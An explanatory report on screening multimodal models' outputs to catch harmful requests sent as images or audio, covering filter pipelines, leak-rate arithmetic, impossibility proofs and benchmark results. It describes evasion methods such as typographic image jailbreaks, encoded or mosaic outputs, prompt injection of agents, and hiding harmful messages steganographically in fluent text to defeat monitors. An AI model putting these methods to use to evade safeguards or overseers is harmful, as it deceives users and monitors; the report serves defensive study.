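# Screening a model's text output to catch harmful requests made through images and audio

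## How a request in an image can pass a text filter, and why its answer may still be caught

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. Some also produce them. Developers who offer these models to the public usually screen both inputs and outputs. Input screening checks the request before the model answers it, and output screening checks what the model produces, before or while it reaches the user. Both practices began with chatbots that handled only text. As late as November 2024, *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) described most existing filters for AI conversations as text-only, unable to take an image as input.

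A filter that reads only typed text will miss a harmful request that someone writes on paper, photographs and uploads. It will also miss a recording of someone speaking the request. One response is to rely more on output screening. If the model answers in writing, the answer is ordinary text that a screen can read, whatever form the request took.

To use a harmless example in place of a dangerous one, suppose a company forbids its assistant to explain how to fold a paper airplane. A user prints "How do I fold a paper airplane?" on a sheet of paper, uploads a photo of it, and types only "Answer the question in the picture."

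### From a photograph to an answer

A language model receives typed text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Images also become vectors, but through a different process. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on models that combine vision and language, describes these models as having a visual encoder, a language model, and some mechanism that connects them. The encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, converts each patch into a vector, and then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch showing half a letter also carries information about the rest of the word. These adjusted vectors are called "visual tokens".

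*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Google's Gemma 3 turns an image into visual tokens. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in all. It then averages neighboring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering an area 56 pixels square. Finally, a linear projection gives each token's vector the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words.

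The two kinds of vector then go into one line. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) writes the combined input as

(v₁, …, v_N, t₁, …, t_M)

where the v's come from the image and the t's from the typed instruction. In the example the v's carry the question about the airplane and the t's carry "Answer the question in the picture." From there the language model does what it always does. It picks each next token according to a probability that depends on everything earlier in the line, image included.

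So the printed question shapes the answer, but no part of the system has to write it out as text, which leaves a text filter no string reading "How do I fold a paper airplane?" to inspect. However, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), also describes systems in which a separate expert model first translates the picture or sound into words, and a developer could run a text filter on those words. Sound is more commonly handled in the same way as pictures. An encoder compresses the recording into vectors and an interface fits them to the language model, so no transcript is needed.

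There is some evidence that a model represents the same content similarly whether it arrives as an image or as text. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) measured how closely a model's internal vectors for images match its vectors for the images' captions, layer by layer. In Molmo-7B, an open model, the match was best at layers 21 to 25. Because a caption describes a picture rather than repeating text printed in it, this result only suggests that a printed question and a typed one produce similar vectors.

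### Input screen, refusal, output screen

In the simplest arrangement, three safeguards stand between the user and the folding instructions.

The input screen comes first and receives the typed sentence. A student might type "Answer the question in the picture" above a photograph of homework, so a developer could block the phrase only by blocking such harmless requests too. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem by pairing stock wording from known attacks, such as an instruction to list the steps of an activity named at the bottom of an image, with harmless pictures, sounds and videos. Even filters built to handle all of these media were over-sensitive to the wording. The trade-off is between the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that a screen passes as safe, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that it blocks.

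A better repair is to let the input screen read the picture. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes running uploaded images through optical character recognition, software that extracts printed text, and then scoring the extracted text for harm. That would probably catch the airplane page. It would not catch a request in which pictures replace the telling words, and the same document describes exactly such "image synonyms", for example a picture of a knife in place of the word "kill". (OpenAI used them to train the model to refuse.)

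Commercial filters also have more ordinary gaps. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* explains that Amazon's cloud service turns the text filter on by default but leaves the customer to switch on the image filter, and that the filter evaluates only the first 100 words of any text in an image. A page of harmless text above the airplane question might therefore get it through. AWS's technical reference for the service lists text and image, but not audio, as permitted input types.

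The next safeguard is the model's own training to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent, and putting the request in a picture can be a jailbreak by itself. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *MLLM-Protector*, using perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model is more likely to write a given text. They prepared one harmless and one harmful reply to each of a set of malicious queries. When the query was typed, the harmful replies averaged 1.93 and the harmless ones 1.24, so the model leaned toward the harmless reply. When the query came with a picture that combined a generated scene and the key phrase in print, the order reversed, with averages of 1.60 for harmful replies and 1.99 for harmless ones.

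Pi and colleagues hypothesize that images act as a "foreign language" that safety training never covered. This fits cases like one in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), where the model MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused a typed request for ways to degrade people of one gender. When the same request came as a picture with typed instructions, the model began a list and then moved into warnings. When the request combined picture, speech and text, it produced detailed harmful steps.

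The weakness can be reduced. OpenAI reported that GPT-4V, after extra training and with a separate refusal system, refused every request in a set of forbidden requests turned into screenshots. A determined attacker would look for requests outside that set.

The output screen comes last and serves as a backstop, meant to catch what earlier safeguards miss. If the model complies, it writes something like "Take a sheet of paper and fold it in half lengthwise", much the same words it would have written for a typed question, and this is the kind of text the filter is built to check. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) object in *SHIELD* that such filters step in only after the model has produced unsafe text. This does waste computation and add delay, but it matters less for safety, provided that the text has not yet reached anyone.

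*AnyMAL* (2023), which presents an early model for several kinds of input, describes a real pipeline of this kind. If an image classifier finds a violation in the picture, the system rejects the whole query. A text classifier checks the typed prompt and then the answer, sentence by sentence if the answer is streaming to the user. Another classifier checks the input image and output text together to catch the uncommon case where each is harmless alone but the combination is not.

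The last two checks in AnyMAL differ in their input. An output-only screen, such as the harm detector that Pi and colleagues built, receives the model's answer without the request. Such a screen is "modality-agnostic" in the loose sense that the form of the request is not part of its input. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the request that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one used at Anthropic, which first assesses the prompt and then re-evaluates the exchange in batches of tokens as the model writes.

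Showing a classifier the request as well as the answer helps less when the request is in a picture. An exchange classifier that reads only text would receive the folding instructions plus the sentence "Answer the question in the picture", which adds almost no information. To gain more, it has to read the photograph, which an attacker can alter. Chi and colleagues tested this on their own filter by altering pixels with full knowledge of how the filter works. It held up much better when classifying answers than when classifying requests (at worst, 27 percent of harmful items got past, against 82 percent), apparently because it relied mainly on the answer and largely ignored the rest. They still recommend adding text-only safeguards.

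### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the case for output screening rests on four claims.

1. The harm is in what the model produces.
2. What the model produces is text.
3. The screen reads that same text, the text the user receives.
4. A screen can judge the text without the request.

All four conditions hold for the airplane example as described so far. When they hold, a competent text screen is as likely to catch the answer to a photographed request as the answer to a typed one. Each can fail, but in quite different circumstances.

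The claim that the harm is in what the model produces does not hold for agents, which are models that can act through other software by sending mail, filling in forms or deleting files. If the photographed page contains an instruction instead of a question, such as to forward the user's address book to a stranger, and the agent does so and writes "Done," the output screen checks only that harmless word. Often the user did not write the instruction. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions placed in material it reads, such as an image or web page, against its user's wishes. A screen could also check the agent's command to the mail program, which is itself text, but "forward these contacts" is not harmful content in the way that a recipe for poison is. It is harmful because the user never wanted it. The appropriate safeguard is an action monitor, which checks each action an agent is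 about to take and can stop it.

Some models can draw or speak, so their output isn't always text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation that is built into the model and can reliably place text inside pictures. A user could therefore ask for the folding instructions as an image of a printed page, which would get the answer past the output filter the same way the question got past the input filter.

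*SentGuard* (2026) screens written answers one sentence at a time. It leaves audio to future work, partly because unsafe content can unfold in sound without clear sentence boundaries. Testing is also limited. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) evaluates its filter on harmful requests in text, images, video and audio, but its tests on responses use only text.

Although the screen reads the text the user receives, it may recognize a harmful answer only after the user has received part of it. Chat services often display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a screen needs four sentences to recognize paper airplane instructions, it will stop the fifth, but the user keeps the first four. A user can also collect the instructions slowly by asking for one fold per conversation. Each fragment looks harmless to the screen, which never sees the whole text that the user ends up with.

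The last claim, that a screen can judge the text without the request, fails when the output is encoded and the key to the code is in the request. Encoded output is an answer written in a cipher, code words or another form that hides its meaning from a screen. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a riddle that asks how to make hydrochloric acid, to which the model replies with talk of "winter's breath" and "sea's gift". Someone who has not read the riddle would see only whimsical writing. The researchers add that many encodings, including base64, can be decoded without knowing the request. The claim still holds for those, as long as the screen can decode them.

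The same failure can occur without any trickery. When asked about a photograph of several objects, a model may reply "the one on the left, and heat it first", which nobody can assess without the photograph. *SingGuard* (2026) makes the general point that text-only evaluation cannot capture risks in answers that depend on an image.

### How many requests leak through

The three safeguards can be put into one formula. A harmful request leaks if the input screen misses it, the model then complies, and the output screen misses the answer:

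P(leak) = P(input screen misses) × P(model complies, given that) × P(output screen misses, given both)

Each term in the product is conditional on the failures before it, so the calculation holds even if the safeguards do not fail independently. Over a set of harmful requests, the product is the attack success rate, the share of those requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the input screen misses one in ten harmful typed requests, the model complies with one in ten of those, and the output screen misses one in ten of the resulting answers. For harmful requests in images, suppose the input screen misses all of them, the model complies with six in ten, and the output screen still misses one in ten of the resulting answers.

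| Invented example | Typed requests | Requests in images |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after the input screen | 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 | 1,000 × 1.0 = 1,000 |
| Answered by the model | 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 1,000 × 0.6 = 600 |
| Harmful answers the output screen stops | 9 | 540 |
| Harmful answers that leak | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 |

The output screen stops 90 percent of the harmful answers in both columns. For typed requests, it stops 9 out of 10, so removing it would raise the number of leaks from 1 to 10. For image requests, it stops 540 out of 600, so removing it would raise the number from 60 to 600. The screen is a backstop for typed requests but nearly the whole defense for image requests, which still produce sixty times as many leaks with the screen in place.

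The jump in compliance from 0.1 to 0.6 is close to what Pi and colleagues measured on LLaVA-7B, where harmful replies rose from about 12 percent for typed requests to 61 percent when the key phrase appeared as print in an image. Ren and colleagues note that models in the LLaVA family lack explicit safety training, so LLaVA is a lenient case. A model that refuses photographed requests as reliably as typed ones would bring the 60 down to 10.

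It is hard to close the gap by improving the output screen alone. To cut the leaks from 60 to 1, its miss rate would have to fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 600. Developers can usually lower a miss rate by making the screen flag more answers, but this also raises the false positive rate, which matters because almost all traffic on a public service is harmless. A false positive rate of 1 percent blocks 10,000 of every million harmless answers. Enabling the input screen to catch even some of the requests would help a lot by comparison. If character recognition cut the input screen's miss rate from 100 percent to 30 percent, with everything else unchanged, the leaks would drop from 60 to 18.

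Because of the words "given both" in the formula, measuring each safeguard separately and multiplying the measurements may give the wrong result. The answers that reach the output screen come from requests that have already got past an input screen and a model, so they are not a random sample, and whatever got them that far may also work on the output screen. Measured values come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests, or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard. Red-teamers who adapt as they go will look for this kind of shared weakness.

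The output screen has the same miss rate in both columns of the table because photographing a question should not by itself change the wording of the answer. A user who also types "Answer the question in the picture, but call the airplane a letter and the folds paragraphs" is changing that wording to get past the output screen. If this raised the screen's miss rate from 0.1 to 0.5 (another invented figure), and the model complied as often as before, 300 of the 1,000 requests would leak.

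## What mathematical results say about judging a text by itself

An output-only screen is a function g of the model's answer y alone, where g(y) = 1 if the screen blocks the answer and g(y) = 0 if it lets the answer through. Two identical answers therefore get the same verdict however the user made the request, whether in text, images or audio.

No experiment is needed to establish this, since it follows from the definition of a function. It is also a weak guarantee, because it covers only identical answers. A developer wants to know the catch rate, the share of harmful answers that the screen blocks (one minus the miss rate). Let D_typed(y) be the probability that a harmful answer to a typed request is the text y, and let D_image(y) be the same for requests in images. Then

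catch rate for typed requests = Σ D_typed(y) × g(y)

catch rate for requests in images = Σ D_image(y) × g(y)

where each sum runs over all possible texts y. The same g appears in both lines. The D's may differ, and if they do, the catch rates may differ too.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a screen blocks 95 percent of harmful answers that come as a clean list of steps, but only 60 percent of those that bury the steps in warnings and digressions. If typed requests produce clean lists 90 percent of the time, the screen catches 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5 percent of their harmful answers. If requests in images produce clean lists only half the time, it catches 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 77.5 percent. The screen has no information about how each request arrived, yet it misses harmful answers to image requests more than twice as often. With different numbers, it could just as easily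 miss harmful answers to typed requests more often.

Real models do change their answers in this way. MiniCPM-o-2.6 did so in *Omni-SafetyBench* when it received the same request in different combinations of picture, speech and text.

The gap between the two catch rates can never exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers, which is half the sum of |D_typed(y) − D_image(y)| over all texts. In the example, the gap is 0.14 and the distance is 0.4, assuming that clean lists read the same in both cases and that rambling answers do too. A developer who showed that a model's harmful answers to typed and photographed requests are nearly the same mix of texts would therefore know that any output-only screen catches nearly the same share of each.

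The results above compare one catch rate with another. Three groups of researchers have published proofs that bear on whether either rate can reach 100 percent without blocking harmless answers.

### Programs, codes and permitted pieces

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues gave three arguments that screening cannot reliably keep forbidden content from a determined user. They published a revised version of the paper as *Position* (2024). They use "censorship" to mean any screening of a model's inputs or outputs. They distinguish semantic rules, which concern what a text means, such as a ban on instructions for tax fraud, from syntactic rules, which concern what it contains, such as a ban on slurs from a given list. Their first two arguments apply only to semantic rules.

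The first results concern answers that contain computer programs. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalizes this: if some programs have a particular property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof starts by assuming that a screen could always tell whether a program deletes the user's files. For any program A, we can write a program B that first simulates A, with no outside effects, and then deletes the files. B deletes the files if and only if A stops, so the screen's verdict on B would reveal whether A stops. No algorithm can determine this for every A.

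Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because real computers have limited memory and real models write answers of limited length. They cite virus detection as evidence that the difficulty persists in practice, which seems right for programs. They also conclude more broadly that judging text by its meaning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every case. This is true of the set of all texts, but only because some texts are programs. It gives no reason to think that ordinary prose is hard to judge. For example, a reader doesn't have to follow the instructions for a paper airplane to know what they are for.

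Glukhov and colleagues' next argument does cover answers of limited length, and it does not depend on programs. It assumes that encoding a forbidden text does not make it acceptable if the recipient can decode it, so a screen that judges by meaning should block every encoded version the user knows how to decode. They also assume that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user specifies, and that the screen cannot tell which codes the user knows.

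For any harmless answer, such as a sentence about the weather, some reversible code turns the airplane instructions into exactly that answer. The user might know this code, so the screen has to block the answer. The same is true of every other text, so the screen can only block everything or block nothing.

The reasoning is valid, but it relies on a very convenient code. Someone must already have a particular set of instructions to design a code that turns them into a particular remark about the weather. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker usually won't know in advance what the answer will be or which texts a screen permits, and would have to use a general-purpose code. The simplest of these produce what looks like nonsense, which a developer could block, although this would annoy some harmless users. Glukhov and colleagues also doubted that the models of the time could follow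 an arbitrary code accurately, but they expected tools that run programs to remove this obstacle. In their example, GPT-4-turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form that other models did not recognize as harmful, but red-teaming is needed to measure how often this succeeds.

According to the 2023 version of the paper, the strict result does not apply to a screen that considers the request along with the answer. The user has to tell the model which code to use, so a screen that reads those instructions could decode the answer. This exception seems to favor exchange classifiers over output-only screens, but an exchange classifier that reads only text loses that advantage if the user puts the instructions in a photograph. This is the only point in these proofs where the form of the request could matter.

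The third argument involves no disguise. It generalizes the case of the user who asks for one fold per conversation. Glukhov and colleagues use the term "mosaic prompt" for this method of requesting harmless parts separately and combining them into something harmful. Their main example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, which someone could assemble from functions that each have ordinary uses. The argument applies to syntactic rules as well as semantic ones. Mosaic prompts usually get past input screening too, because people can ask for harmless parts in harmless ways.

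A mosaic, in which a user assembles a forbidden text from permitted pieces, would get past even a screen that judged every text correctly. Glukhov and colleagues argue that, in the most extreme case, a screen that permits only two different answers can still leak a forbidden text, because the user can treat the answers as 0 and 1 and collect the text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations. A service might well notice so many conversations, but it would have to look at the user's behavior instead of the texts.

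The main limitation is that the user must know how the parts fit together. Someone who asks for the 26 letters of the alphabet has not learned to fold a paper airplane, because putting the letters in the right order requires already knowing the instructions. The risk is greater when the parts contain real information and are easy to assemble, and Glukhov and colleagues say it has to be assessed case by case. They suggest borrowing methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring. They also describe a system that can return only texts approved in advance, which could provide a guarantee but would reduce the model to little more than a large lookup table.

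### Harm hidden in ordinary prose

The argument from codes leaves open whether a screen that read the request and had plenty of computing power could do better. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that in some cases it could not. A revised version appeared as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

Their informal Theorem 4 concerns a screen that receives both the request and the answer. They show that for every language model M, there is another model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that the outputs of M′ are harmful under H′, but no efficient screen can distinguish them from the outputs of M. M′ takes about as long to run as M. The result holds even if the screen runs for longer than either model, provided it does not have enough time to break standard cryptography.

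Ball and colleagues call the measure H′ a harmfulness oracle. It assigns zero to harmless texts and higher numbers to more harmful ones. Neither the model nor the screen has access to the oracle when the model answers a request, although both may have learned from examples of its ratings. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of the oracle as the environment, which eventually "evaluates" a text through its consequences.

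The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make and slow to solve, and Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced them in 1996. Here is a miniature version:

- Multiply two prime numbers, say 7 × 11 = 77. Publish the product and keep the primes secret.
- Ask the solver to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step. The sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, so the solution is 16.
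- The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 1,024. Anyone who knows the primes can replace 1,024 by its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 immediately.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover very large primes from their product. Without the primes, a solver apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help much. The maker can require any number of squarings. No one has proved that this is secure, but cryptographers have relied on the assumption for decades.

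Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful message in an innocent answer. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among the words it might write next. M′ locks the message in a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits and runs M with these digits in place of the random numbers. M could easily have written the resulting answer, and the mix of answers M′ gives is practically the same as M's. The oracle works backward from the answer to the digits, solves the puzzle, reads the message, and rates the answer by how harmful the message is.

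So M′ might write a paragraph about the weather in which the exact choice of words encodes the folding instructions. The coded text is fluent prose, so it avoids the weakness of simple codes. Access to the request doesn't help the screen, because the request contains no key and the only way to get the message is to solve the puzzle.

However, in the formal version of the proof the puzzle requires so many squarings that the user cannot solve it either, and only the oracle can find the harm. This is very different from a person reading an answer and following it. Ball and colleagues note that the proof would still work with an easier puzzle, against correspondingly weaker screens. Someone willing to compute for much longer than the screen does could then perhaps recover the message, but would still need a model built to hide messages this way.

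Ball and colleagues limit the result further. They write that if it is easy to tell whether an answer is harmful, "then output filters are trivial to construct." Their theorem is meant for answers whose harm is difficult to assess, such as a complicated business plan that would cut costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of clients. Step-by-step instructions for something dangerous will often be easy to recognize as harmful. Difficult cases may become more common as models give more elaborate advice, but putting a question in a photograph does not make the answer harder to assess.

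In the preprint, Ball and colleagues discuss the objection that such proofs are contrived. They discuss it for another theorem, about input screens, which they consider their main result. In that proof, the user hides a harmful request inside an innocent one, using a puzzle that the model has time to solve and a weaker screen does not. The researchers grant that the model in this proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that seemed artificial have repeatedly foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of over $60 million from programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that experts had once viewed as a theoretical edge case.

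This reply is fairly convincing for input screens, since an attacker can write the request and choose how to disguise it. It is less convincing for output screens. The attacker would need the model itself to be one that conceals messages in its choice of words, and an ordinary user cannot arrange that by uploading a photograph. A regulator who distrusts a developer's model has more reason to worry about M′ than a developer who is screening its own. (The published version also reports that two older filters passed 59 to 90 percent of the answers they received in small tests with known jailbreaks, but those answers involved no time-lock puzzles.)

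### When a perfect screen exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) asked when a perfect screen is possible, regardless of the resources it needs. The paper is an early preprint, and they disclose that they used AI tools to prepare it, but the central proof is short and uses only textbook facts about computation.

They define a policy as a set B of forbidden texts. A guard is an algorithm that reads a request and an answer, then blocks or passes the answer. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden answer and passes every permitted one. They prove in Theorem 1 that, for a model that could produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable, which means that some algorithm can determine for every text whether it belongs to B.

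An algorithm that decides B can serve as the guard, which proves half of the result. For the other half, if an exact guard exists, the following algorithm decides B. Given any text, it runs the model on every possible request with every possible setting of the model's random numbers, one after another, until the model produces that text. This search always ends, because the model can produce any text. The algorithm then gives the guard the text and the request that produced it, and returns the guard's verdict, which is correct.

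If B is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors, because a guard with only finitely many could be made exact by adding a list of corrections. For the same reason, a guard that blocks everything forbidden will also block infinitely many permitted texts.

The guard in this theorem can read the request, but this doesn't help it, because Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a fixed set of texts. An answer like "the one on the left, and heat it first" is either always forbidden or never forbidden, whatever the request. The theorem therefore assumes that harm is a property of the text alone, which is one of the claims the case for output screening needs. In the argument from codes, by contrast, whether a text is permissible depends on what the recipient can decode.

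Whether a policy is decidable depends on its definition. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on false statements of arithmetic is not, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel. A ban on programs that perform a harmful action is also undecidable. To show this, Amer and colleagues had to adapt Rice's theorem, which concerns the results that programs return, because a program can do harm without returning a result.

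They also consider a ban on messages that lead a reader to do something harmful. They prove that no program can always tell whether a message breaks this ban if the reader is an imaginary one who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this "is not a theorem about persuasion". It also doesn't apply to a person following instructions for folding a sheet of paper, because a person's time and memory are limited.

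Even for an undecidable policy, the theorem does not apply to a model that limits the length of its answers, as chat services do. Such a model has finitely many possible answers, so an exact guard exists in principle, for example a table listing the right verdict for each answer. The table would be enormous, since there are already about 10^143 texts of up to 100 characters using only 26 letters and a space. Theorem 1 leaves open whether a shorter method could give the same verdicts. Amer and colleagues cite work by Ball and colleagues as evidence that efficient screens need not exist even where exact ones do.

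### Actions are easier to police than texts

In Theorem 2, Amer and colleagues prove a parallel result for action monitors. Here the policy is a set of forbidden action sequences, and an exact monitor exists if and only if that set is decidable.

This condition is often much easier to meet. Suppose the rule is that a program must never delete a file. No guard can always determine from a program's text whether it will delete a file. But a monitor can stop the program when it is about to delete one, which prevents every deletion and interferes with nothing else. Amer and colleagues conclude that where exact enforcement is important, controlling what an agent does may be better than judging in advance the text that requests it.

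Three conditions apply: someone must specify the harmful actions in advance, the monitor must observe every action, and it must be able to stop each one. The first is a serious obstacle for prompt injection, where an ordinary action such as sending an email is harmful only because the user did not want it. A developer could have the monitor stop every email and ask the user, but it would then be exactly enforcing a different and more annoying rule. Tests with real agents are needed to measure how well monitors work in practice.

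The theorem does not help when the harm is in the text a program delivers. If the forbidden action is giving someone a text from an undecidable set, the monitor has to judge the text before delivery, which is the same problem a guard has. An ordinary chatbot's only action is to deliver an answer, so its output screen has this problem even if it is called a monitor.

### Infinitely many errors and a low error rate

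A guard can make infinitely many errors and still have an average error close to zero. Amer and colleagues state that their results give no positive lower bound on a guard's average error, and they prove it with a simple construction. For any probability distribution over answers and any small number δ, such as one in a million, some finite list of texts accounts for all but δ of the probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts on this list and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden text, and it blocks a permitted one with probability less than δ. Such a guard exists for every policy, including the undecidable ones, and it still makes infinitely many errors, but only on texts that almost never come up.

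This design is impractical because someone would have to label every text on the list correctly, and for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard from every such list. But it does show that the theorems don't determine a screen's error rate on plainly written answers. They are consistent with a screen that misses half of harmful recipes and with one that misses one in a million. The theorems also apply equally to typed and photographed requests, except where a photograph hides the key to a code, so they give no reason to expect a lower catch rate for images.

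What they do rule out is a general promise that a screen will block everything harmful and nothing else. A low average error is no substitute for such a promise when some users are trying to cause errors. Amer and colleagues express this as a bound. If a fraction α of uses come from adversaries, an adversary gets a forbidden answer past the guard with probability σ, and each such answer causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least

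α × σ × λ

no matter how accurate the guard is on average. For instance, if one use in 10,000 is an attack and one attack in ten succeeds, a million uses will include ten successful attacks. An evaluation based on ordinary traffic could easily overlook errors that make up 0.001 percent of the total. These quantities are inputs to the formula, and no theorem supplies their values.

Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule defining harmful outputs by their meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate and the kind of use and adversary it assumes. Developers have to measure whether a given screen meets such a rule for answers to photographed or spoken requests.

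## Benchmark experiments on screening answers to image and audio requests

A developer could send a model the same harmful requests in photographed and typed form, have people label the answers, and compare the screen's miss rates for the two groups. This would show whether the screen catches answers to photographed requests as often as answers to typed ones. Few published experiments come close to this design. Researchers who test screens on answers usually want to know whether a new screen outperforms an older one, so anyone interested in the form of the request has to calculate the comparison from their tables.

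### One detector, four forms of request

In 2024, Pi and colleagues ran one of the earliest experiments, and the closest to the kind of screening this report covers. They tested their system, MLLM-Protector, on LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-13B, open models that are far weaker than today's. The system's harm detector, built from a language model with 3 billion parameters, reads only the answer. If it flags the answer, a second model uses the flagged answer and the typed part of the request to write a harmless replacement. Neither model receives the image.

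The detector's training data had three sources: questions for which ChatGPT had written one safe and one harmful answer; the existing SafeRLHF dataset, which pairs questions with accepted and rejected answers; and ordinary conversations about images, which were all labeled harmless. The harmful examples were therefore all answers to written questions. The experiment tests whether a detector trained on them also works when the question is in a picture.

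Pi and colleagues used six categories of harm from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that poses each request in four ways: as text alone, with a computer-generated picture of the subject, with a picture of the key phrase in print, and with a generated picture captioned with the key phrase. The text that accompanies the pictures is usually harmless. A GPT model judged whether the final answers were harmful.

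| Form of request | LLaVA-7B: attack success without and with the screen | Share of harmful answers that survived | LLaVA-13B: attack success without and with the screen | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 12.47%, 6.41% | 51% | 17.29%, 8.29% | 48% |
| Generated picture | 17.45%, 5.95% | 34% | 17.07%, 3.63% | 21% |
| Words in a picture | 61.09%, 6.70% | 11% | 62.06%, 1.92% | 3% |
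| Generated picture with words | 61.13%, 13.12% | 21% | 63.13%, 7.86% | 12% |

The surviving share is the attack success rate with the screen divided by the rate without it. It may overstate the detector's miss rate, since some answers the detector catches could still be harmful after rewriting.

The catch rate varied with the form of the request, as the formula in the previous section allows. Surprisingly, the detector did worst on answers to typed requests, which it had trained on, and best on answers to words in a picture. For LLaVA-7B, screening reduced the rate of harmful answers from 12 to 6.4 percent for typed requests and from 61 to 6.7 percent for words in a picture.

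A second benchmark, FigStep, also presents harmful instructions as text in an image, along with a harmless typed prompt. The screen cut attack success from 79.33 to 6.33 percent for LLaVA-7B and from 81.00 to 9.67 percent for LLaVA-13B, so about 8 and 12 percent of harmful answers, respectively, got past it.

I can only conjecture why typed requests came out worst. One possible reason is the mix of subjects, because with LLaVA-7B the screen did poorly on pornography and privacy violations. It barely changed the success rate of typed privacy requests, which was 11.34 percent without it and 10.79 percent with it. If all six categories count equally, pornography and privacy violations together account for 40 percent of the harmful answers to typed requests and 30 percent of those to printed words. Leaving both out lowers the surviving shares to about 30, 18, 5 and 8 percent, in the order of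 the table. The mix of subjects therefore explains most of the gap between printed words with and without a generated picture, but typed requests still come out worst.

The answers may also differ in how openly harmful they are. LLaVA-7B gives harmless replies to most typed requests, and its few harmful replies may be vague or borderline. If printed requests more often produce a full list of steps, the detector can catch those answers more easily.

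Errors by the GPT judge could produce a similar pattern. Suppose it wrongly labels 6 percent of harmless answers as harmful, whatever the form of the request. Even a perfect screen would then seem to leave an attack success rate of 6 percent, which is half the original rate for typed requests but only a tenth of the rate for printed words. The LLaVA-7B results look a lot like this. The LLaVA-13B results fit less well, because the rates after screening range from 1.9 to 8.3 percent. Someone would have to read the answers that passed the screen to choose between these explanations.

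The figures for typed requests are also a little suspect. The malware percentages for picture requests are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests there were 44 requests. But the unscreened figure for typed malware requests to LLaVA-7B, 26.32 percent, would be 11.6 answers out of 44. That figure may come from a different set of requests or from an average over several runs.

### False alarms and rewriting

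In validation tests, the detector wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless answers and missed 0.1 percent of harmful ones in a set that combined the ChatGPT-written examples with ordinary conversations about images. On SafeRLHF, it wrongly flagged 12 percent of harmless answers and missed 18 percent of harmful ones. The harmful answers in both sets responded to written questions, so the miss rate changed by a factor of more than 100 with no change in the form of the request. This suggests that the style and content of an answer can affect detection much more than how the user asked.

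MLLM-Protector rewrites the answers it flags, and a rewritten answer can still be correct. If it blocked them instead, a false positive rate of 15 percent would be intolerable. When Pi and colleagues added the screen to LLaVA-7B, the model's score on GQA, a test of reasoning about photographs, fell only from 62.0 to 60.8. Its score on MM-Vet, another standard test of models that accept images, rose from 30.5 to 30.9.

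Pi and colleagues also tried the main alternative, training the model itself to give safe answers. They retrained LLaVA-7B on about 60,000 pairs of images and text with harmless responses. Its GQA score fell to 49.2 and its MM-Vet score to 19.5, while the success rate of attacks using printed words rose slightly, from 61 to 64 percent. The result shows the appeal of a screen that leaves the model unchanged, but one failed attempt on an early model doesn't rule out such training, and OpenAI had much better results with GPT-4V.

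### A model that judges its own answers

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ECSO, a method in which the model checks its own answers instead of relying on a separate detector. The model answers the request as usual and then judges whether its answer is harmful. If it judges the answer harmful, it describes the image in words, taking the request into account, and answers again using the description instead of the image. The prompt for this second attempt asks for a harmless and ethical answer.

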